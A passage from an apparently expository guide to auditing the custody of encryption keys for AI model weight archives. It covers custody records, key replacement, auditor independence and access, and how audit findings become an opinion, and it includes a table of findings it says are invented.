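If the early logs are missing and the tests would reveal a copy only 10% of the time, passing them lowers the chance that a copy exists only to 3.6%. A key whose early logs survive could pass exactly the same tests, so how much a pass lowers that chance depends on the quality of the surviving records.

If the key was generated inside a module and was never extractable, and the module worked as designed, any copy must have come from cloning or the manufacturer's backup method. The auditor can then concentrate on the modules, backups and credentials that could have been involved. If someone generated the key on a laptop and imported it, the auditor can't limit the search this way, because the key could have been copied anywhere before the import.

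An unbroken custody record also helps rule out unauthorised copying. It should begin with the key's generation and account for every module, backup and share from then on. At each handover, the receiver's record should match the sender's. The PCI Security Standards Council's possible signs of compromise include a missing device, a seal number that disagrees with the log, and a failure to document shared control of a key since its creation. An archive could treat undocumented periods the same way, which would require the developer to investigate a two-month gap in the record instead of assuming that nothing happened.

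### When to replace the key

Replacing a key is sometimes quicker than investigating its history. A machine that can re-encrypt 1 GB per second needs about 33 minutes for a 2 TB model and 11 hours for 20 such models. An investigation of four years of missing records could take weeks and still be inconclusive.

Replacing the key is the better choice if someone could have read it in plain form, if its custody record has an unexplained gap, or if it came from a module with a known flaw in its random number generator. The card industry requires replacement once a company confirms a compromise. The company must also replace every key that the compromised one encrypted, and the new key must not be a variant of the old one. For a weight archive, this means creating a new wrapping key and new data keys, then re-encrypting the weights.

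The benefit depends on whether the developer can find and destroy every copy of the old ciphertext, so that a stolen key no longer decrypts anything. If an outside storage company has lost a disk holding a copy, the old key still decrypts it, and the auditor should not describe the problem as solved.

Replacing a key briefly leaves the data keys and weights unencrypted, and a mistake could destroy the only good copy. If a key has a complete record and has passed every test, the developer has little reason to take those risks. If staff do replace a key, they should keep the old one until they have decrypted each new file and compared it with the original.

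### Independence, access and the auditor as a risk

An auditor who helped to design an archive has a reason not to find faults in it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires assessors to disclose every service their company offers the client, including any security device the company made, configured or manages, and to describe what they did to avoid a conflict of interest. An archive's auditor should do the same and also disclose who pays the fee, since the developer will normally choose and pay the auditor.

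The auditor also needs enough access to detect a staged demonstration, but doesn't need a real key, a custodian's card or a standing login. The auditor can choose the commands and watch while staff type them. Many checks don't require access to the module. Entrust's *nShield Key Attestation Verifier v1.0.2 Application Note* explains that an attestation bundle can be checked without a module, so the auditor can do this in another office.

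If an auditor must have a login, it should have as few permissions as possible. According to Microsoft, getting an attestation from Azure Managed HSM requires either the general Crypto User role or a custom role with permission to get key information. The custom role is safer because an auditor doesn't need to use the keys. Staff should delete the role afterwards, along with the dummy keys and any test domain.

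Physical access raises a similar problem. For the most sensitive AI systems, Thiergart and colleagues allow unescorted access to protected areas only to people with the highest clearance, and require them to work in pairs. Few outside auditors will have that clearance, so staff will have to escort them. The escort can limit what the auditor touches, but the auditor should choose which safe to open.

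Attackers could also use the auditor's equipment. Ledger's researchers attacked a module from the computer it was plugged into, and malware on an auditor's laptop could do the same. It is safer for the auditor to supply test scripts in advance, let the developer's staff inspect them, and run them on the developer's computer. Both sides can compare hashes of the scripts on the day so that neither can substitute a different version.

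The auditor's notes may be the most useful thing for a thief to steal. Assessors in the payment card industry keep working papers with configuration data, interview notes and screenshots. The equivalent file for an archive would show where the modules are, who holds their cards and which tests failed. The developer could keep the most sensitive papers on its own premises and give the auditor a hash of them to detect later changes. The auditor needs to encrypt any other notes and set a date for destroying them.

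### From findings to an opinion

The PCI Security Standards Council gives assessors five possible results for each requirement: in place, in place with a compensating control, not applicable, not tested and not in place. An assessor must check that a requirement doesn't apply before recording it as not applicable. A plan to meet a requirement next month doesn't count as having it in place. The assessor also has to describe what they saw instead of stating that they verified the requirement.

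These rules would make an archive's audit much more informative than a single pass or fail. The following findings are invented:

| Finding | Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 398 of 400 keys match the policy, but two are extractable without wrap-with-trusted | Not in place | Someone with an ordinary login could have exported those two keys |
| The module refused every forbidden export, but the alert took six hours instead of 15 minutes | Not in place | The module blocks the routes that the auditor tried, but staff may not respond to an intruder in time |
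| The developer bought seven modules and can account for six | Not in place | A copy of every key that was in the missing module may exist |
| Staff passed all restoration tests, and the drill took 27 hours | In place | The custodians who took part can restore a key within the promised two days |
| The cloud provider did not let the auditor inspect its hardware | Not tested | The conclusion depends on the provider's own certificates |

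With the module missing, the auditor can't give a favourable opinion on copying, however well the other tests went, but the good result for restoration still stands. The auditor should give a separate conclusion for each claim, because an average would hide the one fault that a thief could use.

On copying, the auditor should report only what the records support, because no audit can establish that no unauthorised copies exist. The auditor could report, for example, that they found no sign of unauthorised copying in records from a stated period, apart from one missing module, and that no records survive from before that period. They should also state the assumptions they could not test, such as that the custodians did not collude and that the firmware has no unknown flaws.

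The conclusion about settings applies only to the day of the test, because an engineer could change an attribute the next morning. The developer should therefore run the attribute script every day and send the results to someone outside the custody team. A firmware update, a new module, a change of custodian or a real restoration is a reason to repeat the tests it affects before the next scheduled audit.
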